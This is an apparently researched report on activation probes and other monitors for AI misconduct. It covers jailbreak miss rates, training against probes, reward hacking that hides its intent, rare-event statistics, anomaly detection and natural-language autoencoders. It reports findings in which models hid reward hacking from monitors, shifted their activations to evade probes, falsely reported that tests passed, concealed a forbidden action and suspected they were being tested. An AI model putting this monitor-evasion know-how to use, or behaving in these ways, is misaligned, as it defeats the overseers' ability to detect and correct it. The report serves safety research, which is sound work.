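Adversarial prompts do not change the model's weights. Attackers try many wordings and keep the ones that work, so these prompts tend to differ from the plain harmful requests that probes are usually trained on. Miss rates vary with the kind of attack. The rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed about 2% of known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

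Rewarding innocent-looking reasoning changes the weights of the model a probe monitors, even when the training isn't aimed at the probe. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. An obvious remedy for reward hacking is to deduct reward when a text monitor finds suspicious plans in the reasoning trace. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025 and report in *CoT Monitoring* that a modest amount of such training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much of it, the agents still hacked at a significant rate but hid their intent in the trace. A probe fitted to the earlier model won't have been trained on examples that combine misconduct with harmless-looking reasoning.

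This combination can also arise when training doesn't reward it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which discourages outputs that differ from the original model's. The trained model reward hacked while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem.

Training pushes against a probe most directly when the probe's score is part of the reward. This favours any response that does well on the task and scores low on the probe, including both honest successes and misconduct that the probe misses. Earlier work reviewed in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) shows that deliberately optimised inputs or training can defeat probes.

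### Why aimed pressure differs from drift

In a long trace, how activations shift depends on what the model is writing about, and the shift may or may not align with the probe's weight vector w. But training against the probe selects for changes that lower its score.

Even weak selection for low probe scores adds up over repeated training updates. Suppose a model writes 16 equally successful responses to the same prompt, and their probe scores have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will on average be about 1.8 below the mean. If the reward penalizes high scores, the next update makes that response more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. This doesn't happen during ordinary long inference, because no step selects for states that lower the probe's score.

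Drift and pressure from a penalty also cause different errors. Drift can raise or lower scores, so it can cause both false alarms and missed misconduct. The penalty mostly causes misses, and these are for the misconduct that earns the most reward. A test set collected beforehand is therefore a less reliable guide to how a probe performs under pressure, since training can push the model toward cases the test set left out.

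To separate a change in the model from a change in the text, researchers run the same text through the model before and after training and subtract one probe score from the other. Any sizeable difference must come from the new weights. They call this difference representation drift. The name is confusing in this report because long inference leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't cause this kind of drift.

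Without pressure against the probe, more reasoning may help it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on a model's last four layers to detect reward hacking in reasoning of roughly 64 to 512 tokens. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), making a misaligned model reason for longer strengthened the internal hacking signal. The survey calls the signal "unmaskable", which is much too strong, because the traces were short and the signal could still weaken if it were penalised.

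### When the reasoning fools a text monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) tests whether a probe still works after training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning. The researchers trained open models on a reward that combined task success with a text monitor's verdict on the reasoning. They used two environments where cheating could earn the reward: basic programming problems, which the model could also solve honestly, and a puzzle called Largest Island, set up so that only cheating would work.

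In both, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating, and the text monitor stopped catching them. Linear probes on the activations at the same reasoning tokens kept high recall. This result is encouraging, and it fits the training setup, in which the reward depended on the text monitor's output and gave the models no reason to lower the probe's score.

High recall means little without a low false-positive rate. That rate is hard to measure in the Largest Island environment because a model that has learned that only cheating is rewarded produces few honest successes. It was also hard to measure on the benchmarks Goodfire used.

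The recall result also doesn't fully support the title's claim that the model "still knows", because the probe may be detecting something in the rewritten text that the text monitor missed. *A False Average* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-8B separated disguised hacks from honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.94, while Qwen's own verdicts had an AUROC of 0.57. Qwen was only reading other models' transcripts, so the signal must have come from the text, as it must have when *AgentDecept* probed GLM on Gemini's transcripts.

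Another reason for caution is that classifiers that read only the text did about as well as activation probes in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). The paper studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoning about security vulnerabilities, with probes that read the average activation over the first 256 reasoning tokens. The probes had no greater advantage over the text classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a larger model. This comparison favours text somewhat, because the labels recorded whether a given step appeared in the trace. The study also did not test a model trained to disguise its reasoning.

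As a control, the researchers could replay the disguised traces through the original model, which never learned to cheat, and train the same kind of probe on its activations. If recall stayed as high, the evidence would be in the text, and a better text monitor could find it too. If recall dropped sharply, the trained model's activations would contain information missing from the text.

When a model hacked, its activations during the reasoning diverged from those during the answer, so a developer can't assume that a probe fitted on one will work on the other.

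### What training against a deception probe produces

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the probe's score does affect the reward. Earlier work had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which makes concealment almost inevitable. Taufeeque and colleagues instead trained models against a deception probe in a more realistic coding environment, where the model discovers by itself that it can pass by writing the expected test results into its program. They sorted the results into three outcomes.

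| Outcome | What the model does | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | Doesn't deceive | A strong enough KL penalty together with a strong enough probe penalty |
| Obfuscated policy | Hacks, and writes deceptive text that the probe doesn't flag | The probe penalty |
| Obfuscated activations | Hacks, and its activations for deceptive text no longer trigger the probe | Changes in the model's representations during reinforcement learning, with or without a probe penalty |

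Taufeeque and colleagues found that a penalty on activations (last row) encouraged only the obfuscated policy. This is surprising because such a penalty might be expected to teach the model to disguise its activations. They also show that theory predicts the finding for policy-gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The reason is visible in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Let θ be the weights, π(y) the probability that the model writes response y, and R the reward, which includes the probe's penalty. The probe reads activations, so R depends on θ as well as on y. The gradient of the average reward is

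E[R·∇log π(y)] + E[∇R].

The first term makes high-reward responses more likely. The second would change how the model represents a given response so that the probe scores it lower. Policy-gradient methods treat each reward as a fixed number and use only the first term, so they directly train the model to write different text, but not to represent the same text differently. The representations may still shift as a side effect of the weight changes.

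The same explanation makes the honest outcome plausible. A strong KL penalty keeps the model close to its original version, and the probe was trained on activations like that version's. If the probe penalty is also heavy, honest work can become the easiest way to earn reward. But a strong KL penalty also limits what the model can learn, so a developer training for capability will be tempted to weaken it.

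### Penalising reward hacking with a probe or a judge

The largest set of experiments is in Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, usually ten times per setting. In the main environment, the model solves programming problems and can cheat by replacing the function that tests its code. It learned to do this in every unmonitored run on the standard problems.

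They then deducted reward whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a probe with the hard-maximum design from Kramár and colleagues, trained on four datasets of deception and related behaviour that had nothing to do with this environment. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the response.

Whether hacking earns more than an honest attempt depends on the monitor's error rates. A response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor has recall r, a hack earns 3.5 − 3r on average. The model was solving about 35% of problems honestly when hacking began to rise sharply, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f on average, where f is the false-positive rate. Hacking therefore earns more whenever r − f is below 0.65. Wong and colleagues do this calculation for a simulated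 monitor that is right 90% of the time, and the same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Monitor before training | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Average reward, hack | Average reward, honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | n/a | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | n/a | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe | 0.84 | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
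| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 0.82 | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 0.84 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.91 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

With either the deception probe or the Qwen3 235B judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. This is unsurprising for the probe, which missed half of the hacks even before the model had adapted to it, so hacking already earned more reward than honest work. Much of this failure is probably the ordinary problem of applying a probe to a type of misconduct that wasn't in its training data.

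But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The simulated monitors make their mistakes at random, so the model has no pattern to learn. The one with 70% accuracy gives hacking about the same advantage as the probe does, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the realistic monitors. The two judges with nearly identical recall also led to different results. The model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

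Wong and colleagues also found that the model first settled on hacks that the probe had missed from the start. The activations shifted only after hacking had become common. This lowered the trained model's probe scores below the original model's scores for the same text, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its activations, which contradicts Taufeeque and colleagues. The shift was concentrated at layer 22, which the probe was reading, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9. It vanished when they used the probe for screening, dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Both findings would be hard to explain if the shift were just a by-product of reinforcement learning. However, the size of the penalty signal correlated only weakly with the size of the shift (−0.24). The two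 studies used different environments, and the disagreement is still open.

All this happened in responses of at most 1,536 tokens, with the model's reasoning mode off, so training can make a probe fail badly even without long inference.

Looking for a better design, Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on this particular hack, using responses from three unmonitored runs. Its initial AUROC was 0.983. When they repeated those three runs with the probe, it prevented hacking completely and its scores didn't shift. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but there its scores shifted by −0.32, more than the weaker probe's had. Those seven runs used an easier mix of problems, which may itself have reduced hacking. The shift is still worrying, because a model can apparently behave well in training while the probe monitoring it becomes less reliable.

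Screening avoided the shift, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also put more pressure on the probe. At the strongest setting, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag. Using easier problems reduced hacking without changing the monitor, and only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack on the easiest set.

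Of the other two environments, one rewards agreeing with a patient's wrong guess about a diagnosis, and the other rewards padding biographies with invented facts. Combining a lower threshold and easier problems with either screening or a stronger judge often helped a lot.

| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking, first design | Change in hacking, improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
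| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The medical results matched those of a model trained with no loophole to exploit. But the improved medical probe used a threshold that flagged 48% of harmless responses in a test. A developer can tolerate that in training, where a false alarm wastes one practice answer, but an operator couldn't use the probe as an alarm at that threshold. In the biography environment, the probe's recall was 68% on test data and about 30% on the hacks that emerged in training. Where the probe and the judge differed clearly, the judge did better, so reading activations doesn't make a monitor harder to defeat once its output affects the reward.

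### Is a probe left out of training more trustworthy?

Some safety researchers want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training altogether, so that the tools remain an independent test of the finished model. Wehner and Fritz note that one critic has called training against them "The Most Forbidden Technique".

The clearest evidence for keeping a probe out of the training reward comes from a small student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). They trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a probe to predict whether its answer is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the probe raised the probe's AUROC from about 0.91 to 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. When they used the same probe as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points, because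 the model learned stylistic habits that only correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

The layer results from Wong and colleagues support the same conclusion. They fitted probes to the same data at five layers but used only one in the reward. Scores from the unused probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 didn't fall. *When Monitors Fail* reports a case where the pressure was on a text monitor and the unused probes kept their recall.

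Leaving a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against the Qwen3 235B judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in the training dropped by 30% to 34%. Monitors with similar blind spots can evidently fail together, and two probes fitted to the same examples may well share them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that activations can stop triggering a probe even without a penalty.

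Wehner and Fritz even found a case where training with a probe damaged probe-based detection less than training without one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to be less toxic by teaching it to prefer the less toxic of two of its own responses. When a text classifier chose the preferred response, probes left out of the training ended with an AUROC of 0.866, and newly fitted probes reached 0.770. When a probe chose, the figures were 0.938 and 0.926. They ran each condition only once, and the result may not carry over to deception because toxicity is easy to see in the text.

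*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) makes the strongest case for using probes in training. It puts the probe's score directly into the loss function, so training can change the activations without changing the words. A frozen probe failed quickly because the activations moved to the harmless side while the harmful behaviour continued. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, models complied with fewer harmful requests and lied less under pressure. A new probe fitted afterwards separated the classes about as well as one fitted to the original model.

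That last result shows that the information was still there, but this alone doesn't make a monitor reliable. The probe was refitted on a fixed set of labelled completions, and a probe that classifies those correctly may still miss forms of misconduct that training has since favoured. Refitting also requires correct labels, which researchers lack for strategic deception.

On balance, a probe that played no part in training deserves more trust than the same probe after its score has been used to train the model. The case for this is fairly strong for frozen probes and weak for probes that developers refit and retest. Even if training against a probe makes the probe less reliable, the model may behave better and leave less to catch. A sensible developer could use some probes in training, hold out others that rely on different data and layers, and test the held-out probes on the final weights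 with fresh examples.

Keeping a probe out of training is also a matter of degree. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one that scores best on the reserved probe, the probe has influenced the result. That pressure is much weaker than in a typical run by Wong and colleagues, in which the monitor scored 256 responses at each of 400 steps, about 100,000 in all. But it grows each time the developer rejects a model and trains another.

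## Rare activations and rare misbehaviour

Training against a monitor favours misconduct that the monitor's examples left out. Misconduct can also be missing from those examples because it seldom happens. Rare misconduct is easy to confuse with rare activations, but either can occur without the other. An agent transcribing a medieval tax register may enter a rare internal state while working honestly. In Ramjee's experiment, the late reasoning vectors of a model with a planted flaw looked much like those of a harmless model. In some of Goodfire's agent tests, reward hacking was so common that honest runs were unusual.

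When misconduct is rare, developers have too few examples for training and testing, even if a probe could detect it easily. Rare activations are a problem if the probe's training set left them out. Fixing that requires examples of those states, including harmless examples.

### How much a few hundred cases can show

Suppose a probe catches all 300 cases of misconduct in a test. If the cases are independent, Gao's formula for false alarms also works for misses, and it gives the highest miss rate p compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

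(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The probe could therefore still be missing about 1% of cases. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three.

It is hard to collect 300 cases of rare misconduct. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, developers would have to examine about three million runs to find 300 cases, and they would find only the kinds they could recognise. They could write the cases themselves, but 30 variations on each of ten scenarios are not independent. If the monitor either catches or misses all the variations of a given scenario, the test provides only as much evidence as ten independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

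False alarms are a bigger problem when misconduct is rare. If 100 out of a million cases are misconduct, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the monitor's 10,089 alarms (0.89%) are correct. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC don't depend on how common misconduct is, so reporting them on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases doesn't reveal how few alarms would be correct when misconduct is rare.

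For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 33,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. A company with a popular chatbot can collect that many short chats in minutes, but 33,000 day-long agent runs would be extremely expensive.

The monitor in the example is still useful, because it cuts the number of cases that need a closer look by 99% and still catches 90% of the misconduct. If a second monitor with the same error rates but independent errors checked the flagged cases, it would flag 81 cases of misconduct and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the final alarms would be correct. In practice, the two monitors would probably miss some of the same misconduct and raise some of the same false alarms.

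### Estimating how often misconduct happens

Calculating precision requires the rate of misconduct, but a small test may contain no misconduct. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this rate from such tests. A request that got a safe reply may still have had a small chance of getting a harmful one, and they measure this chance for each request by sampling many replies or computing the probability of a particular harmful reply.

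If p is the highest chance of misbehaviour on any single request among n, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing harmful instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n would shrink it to 2.67 and then to 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a chance of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

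Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With that accuracy, a developer can tell whether to expect one harmful reply or a thousand. But the test and deployment requests came from the same distribution, so the results don't show whether developers can use short chats to predict misconduct in long agent runs. Running a day-long task hundreds of times to measure the chance of misconduct would also be very expensive.

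Importance sampling needs fewer runs than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds a vector to a model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, samples from this altered model, and weights each reply to correct for the change. If the altered model writes a given harmful reply with probability 0.1 and the original with probability 0.0001, that reply gets a weight of 0.001 each time it appears. The method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. For a long trace, though, the weight is a product of thousands of ratios, one per token, so a few traces with large weights could easily dominate the estimate.

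All these estimates depend on which prompts the researchers sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely 12 models were to show a severe behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, and found that the probability varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Forecasts also estimate only how many cases to expect, so the monitor still has to find them.

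### Learning a rare pattern from few examples

A probe trained on few examples can fit them perfectly and still learn nothing useful. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions can nearly always separate 100 examples without error, even if their labels are random.

Some irrelevant features will match a small set of labels by chance. Suppose a developer has five examples of misconduct and five harmless ones, and describes each by 16,384 features. If each feature is present half the time, regardless of the label, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all five examples of misconduct and none of the harmless ones. About 16 irrelevant features will therefore separate the two groups perfectly. With ten examples of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.016.

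Adding examples doesn't remove a correlation that comes from how the developer collected the data. If every known case of sabotage comes from a run in which the agent's tests kept failing, a probe may learn to detect failing tests instead. It would then raise many false alarms, because failing tests are common in honest runs too, and it would miss sabotage in runs where the tests passed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found correlates like this in public datasets. One internal feature separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. Another identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUROC of 0.78, although it responded to strings of numbers.

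They found these features with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a short list of active features, many of them interpretable. A probe built on these features might therefore need fewer examples and be less likely to learn an accidental correlation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For scarce data and class imbalance, they tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of five ordinary methods, then choosing the best method on validation data, improved test results.

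It didn't on average, whether there were two training examples or 1,024, and whether positive cases made up 5% or 95% of the data. In a direct comparison, one sparse-autoencoder probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong. The imbalance test is only a mild version of the problem, because positives at 5% are 500 times as common as misconduct that happens once in 10,000 cases.

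The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data. In one, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature with a clear meaning can therefore still be too narrow. Removing features that looked irrelevant helped on two of the three datasets Kantamneni and colleagues examined, but recovered only a small part of the loss.

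Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its probes only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features retained recall much better than probes on raw activations, and they outperformed attention probes.

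Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, much of the text was in Japanese, and its probes labelled single tokens instead of whole prompts. Its autoencoder also had only eight features per activation dimension, compared with about 32 in most earlier work. Larger autoencoders tend to split a concept into narrower features, which could explain a "living room" feature that works only in English.

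Kantamneni and colleagues have the stronger evidence about average performance because they tested many tasks and Goodfire tested only one. In Goodfire's own data, the advantage of sparse-autoencoder probes disappeared on English text, and a small fine-tuned text classifier matched the best probe on one measure of recall and beat it on another. A developer should probably try a sparse-autoencoder probe when the training data are synthetic, but shouldn't assume it will be more reliable.

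According to an appendix to the Rakuten study, Goodfire split messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, partly because activation vectors tend to grow in magnitude with more context, which can make it harder for probes to generalise. A linear probe gives larger vectors more extreme scores, so this growth could cause a threshold failure. Splitting the text avoids the problem but leaves the probe without the earlier context. Rescaling every activation to the same magnitude might work better for misconduct that develops over a long run.

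An activation can also be rare because familiar concepts occur in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on data where concept 1 appeared with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, then tested them on concepts 1 and 3 together. Both methods failed when there were more concepts than dimensions. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap, so two concepts that never appeared together in training can interfere. Sparse coding, which searches for the best short list of features for each activation separately, succeeded in this artificial setting.

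### Flagging whatever is unlike normal

Anomaly detection needs no examples of misconduct. It learns what activations look like in trusted data and flags those that are far away, without identifying what is wrong. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from trusted activations with mean μ is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For example, suppose activations have two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on an ordinary ruler, at 2.83. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together and (2, −2) breaks that pattern.

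Estimating the correlations among thousands of numbers takes a lot of trusted data, so some detectors ignore them and only divide each number by its own standard deviation. Both points in the example then have a distance of 2.83, so the detector misses the broken pattern. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version because its clearest signs of misbehaviour appeared in numbers that hardly vary in trusted data, where even a small change adds a lot to the distance.

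*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on models that answer correctly when the prompt contains one set of names and use a faulty rule when it contains another. It trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested whether they could detect the faulty mode on harder questions with new names. The Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. Detectors for Llama averaged close to chance on questions about city populations and on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rules.

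Detectors that read activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so changing the distance measure made little difference. They also detected the faulty mode about as well when its answer happened to be right as when it was wrong. A detector like this detects that the model is working differently, but someone still has to find out whether the difference matters.

Detectors perform much better when they are trained on labelled examples of harm. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used six models to compare a linear probe trained on labelled examples with detectors trained only on safe inputs. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, and that of the plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.76 to 0.91. Their own simplest method, which clusters safe inputs and measures the distance to the nearest cluster, ranged from 0.76 to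 0.94.

That method compares only the sparse-autoencoder features that are most often active on safe inputs, so a feature that never appears in safe data adds nothing directly to the distance. The method still did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance or better on most of the models. The unsafe inputs must therefore have differed in how strongly they activated common features, so harmful requests can be detected without producing rare ones.

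In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how far a customer-service agent's activations were from those in successful runs. Failure was the usual outcome, with only 64 of 660 runs succeeding. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up before finishing the task, without any error message. Scoring each run by its most distant step gave an AUROC of 0.787 for detecting failure, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps alone. After they removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC of the distance fell to 0.679.

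Part of that drop probably occurs because a longer run has more chances to produce one distant step. The remaining signal is modest but real, and a probe trained on labelled failures did slightly worse than the distance. This is some evidence that unusual states accompany failures by the agent, but not that they accompany errors by a probe. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the distance to decide which runs people should review first, because most alarms would be false where failures are rare.

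An anomaly detector calibrated on short chats may well flag most long runs, harmless or not. It could still be useful alongside a probe, as a warning that the activations differ from the probe's training data. *Hodoscope* (2026) examines agents' actions instead of their activations. It looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in another, and people then judge whether those actions are misconduct. Comparing long runs with short ones in this way could show what has changed without treating everything unfamiliar as suspicious.

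### A state that builds up before cheating

A monitor might also detect conditions that make misconduct more likely. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that precedes reward hacking. They had three open models write short stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no hacking and didn't state outright how the task was going. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the stories that went well from the average for those that went badly, and called the resulting direction task badness.

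They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the component of the activation along this direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before a cheat. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77, and the two groups began to diverge about five turns before the cheat.

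Changing the state also changed the behaviour. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered the rate to 39%. Subtracting a random direction had no effect, though subtracting a nostalgia direction lowered the rate to 83%. Subtracting twice the moderate amount stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. The moderate amount was about ten times the natural rise, so ordinary changes in this state probably explain only part of the cheating.

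This makes some cheating easier to predict, but not reliably enough for an alarm. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness reached the level at which other runs cheated. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.77 would catch about 10% of the cheating runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The researchers also measured each rise up to the turn where the cheat happened, or up to the typical turn for the other runs. A live monitor couldn't know these endpoints in advance.

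After Qwen cheated, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, compared with 5.6% in runs where it kept failing honestly. A monitor that read the task-badness direction only at the end would therefore rank the cheating runs as less worrying than the honest failures.

The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs, so a monitor relying on it would raise false alarms on honest failures. In Gemma, task badness rose less before cheating, and steering had no effect on a second task where the rules about cheating were ambiguous.

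Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues didn't test whether a misconduct probe fails when task badness is high, so their study doesn't show that probes fail in unusual states. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a direction derived from short stories was still informative after many turns of failed coding. But it also suggests that cheating may become more likely late in long tasks, as failures on a hard problem accumulate and the agent reaches states that short training examples don't cover.

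### Describing activations without labels

A probe scores an activation for a concept its developer chose, whereas a natural-language autoencoder describes the activation in words without anyone choosing a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these autoencoders at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short description, and the other reconstructs the activation as ĥ from that description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², which rewards descriptions that contain what the second copy needs to rebuild the activation. The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

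Nobody had to label activations as deceptive or honest. But both copies first learned from summaries written by another model, because otherwise the descriptions could turn into nonsense that still allowed good reconstruction.

The descriptions sometimes revealed things the model hadn't written. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable to claim that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. On seven of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although it didn't say so in any of them.

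The best evidence on rare concepts comes from an auditing exercise on a model that Anthropic had trained, using invented research, to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI replies. Automated auditors with a natural-language autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the model's training data. The autoencoder's own training text didn't mention the invented research, though the autoencoder started as a copy of the model that had learned it. Auditors with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text gained no reliable advantage. A tool can evidently read a state that its training text never covered.

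The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, one might name a king who doesn't appear in the text, though the descriptions usually get the general theme right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words, so a probe might detect something the descriptions leave out.

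Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so the compute needed to describe the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample can miss brief signals. If 1% of a transcript's tokens carry evidence of misconduct, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of it 61% of the time. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to decide whether to blackmail an engineer. Suspicion that the scenario was a test was detected less often from 50 sampled descriptions than it appeared openly in the model's output.

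The evidence that the descriptions reveal behaviour before it happens is mixed. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the reply began in all five transcripts that the researchers studied. But when the model concealed a discrepancy between a tool's output and its own answer, the descriptions referred to deception only when it reached the misreported answer. These are individual cases, and the study didn't measure how often descriptions precede misconduct or compare them with a probe's errors in unusual states.

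The two methods could still work well together. Developers might read descriptions of a few hundred activations from a long run and suspect a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. They could then collect examples of it and train a probe, which takes little enough compute to run on every token.

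## What is known from monitors in use

Companies have put activation probes into live systems mainly because the probes cost little to run. Kramár and colleagues note that using a language model to check every exchange could double the cost of a service if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. Most known deployments are meant to detect users who misuse a model. Far less is public about probes designed to detect misconduct by the model itself.

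### Who runs probes, and for what

Google uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed that deployment, report error rates on test sets but not on live traffic. Their probes monitor only the user's input, so even low error rates on live traffic would be weak evidence about long inference.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that block jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that judges each reply together with the conversation before it, because attackers could exploit the previous version, which judged replies in isolation. Classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The system also uses linear probes, which Kramár and colleagues say read every layer of the model. Anthropic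 calls the system production-grade and reports that it uses much less compute and produces fewer refusals than before.

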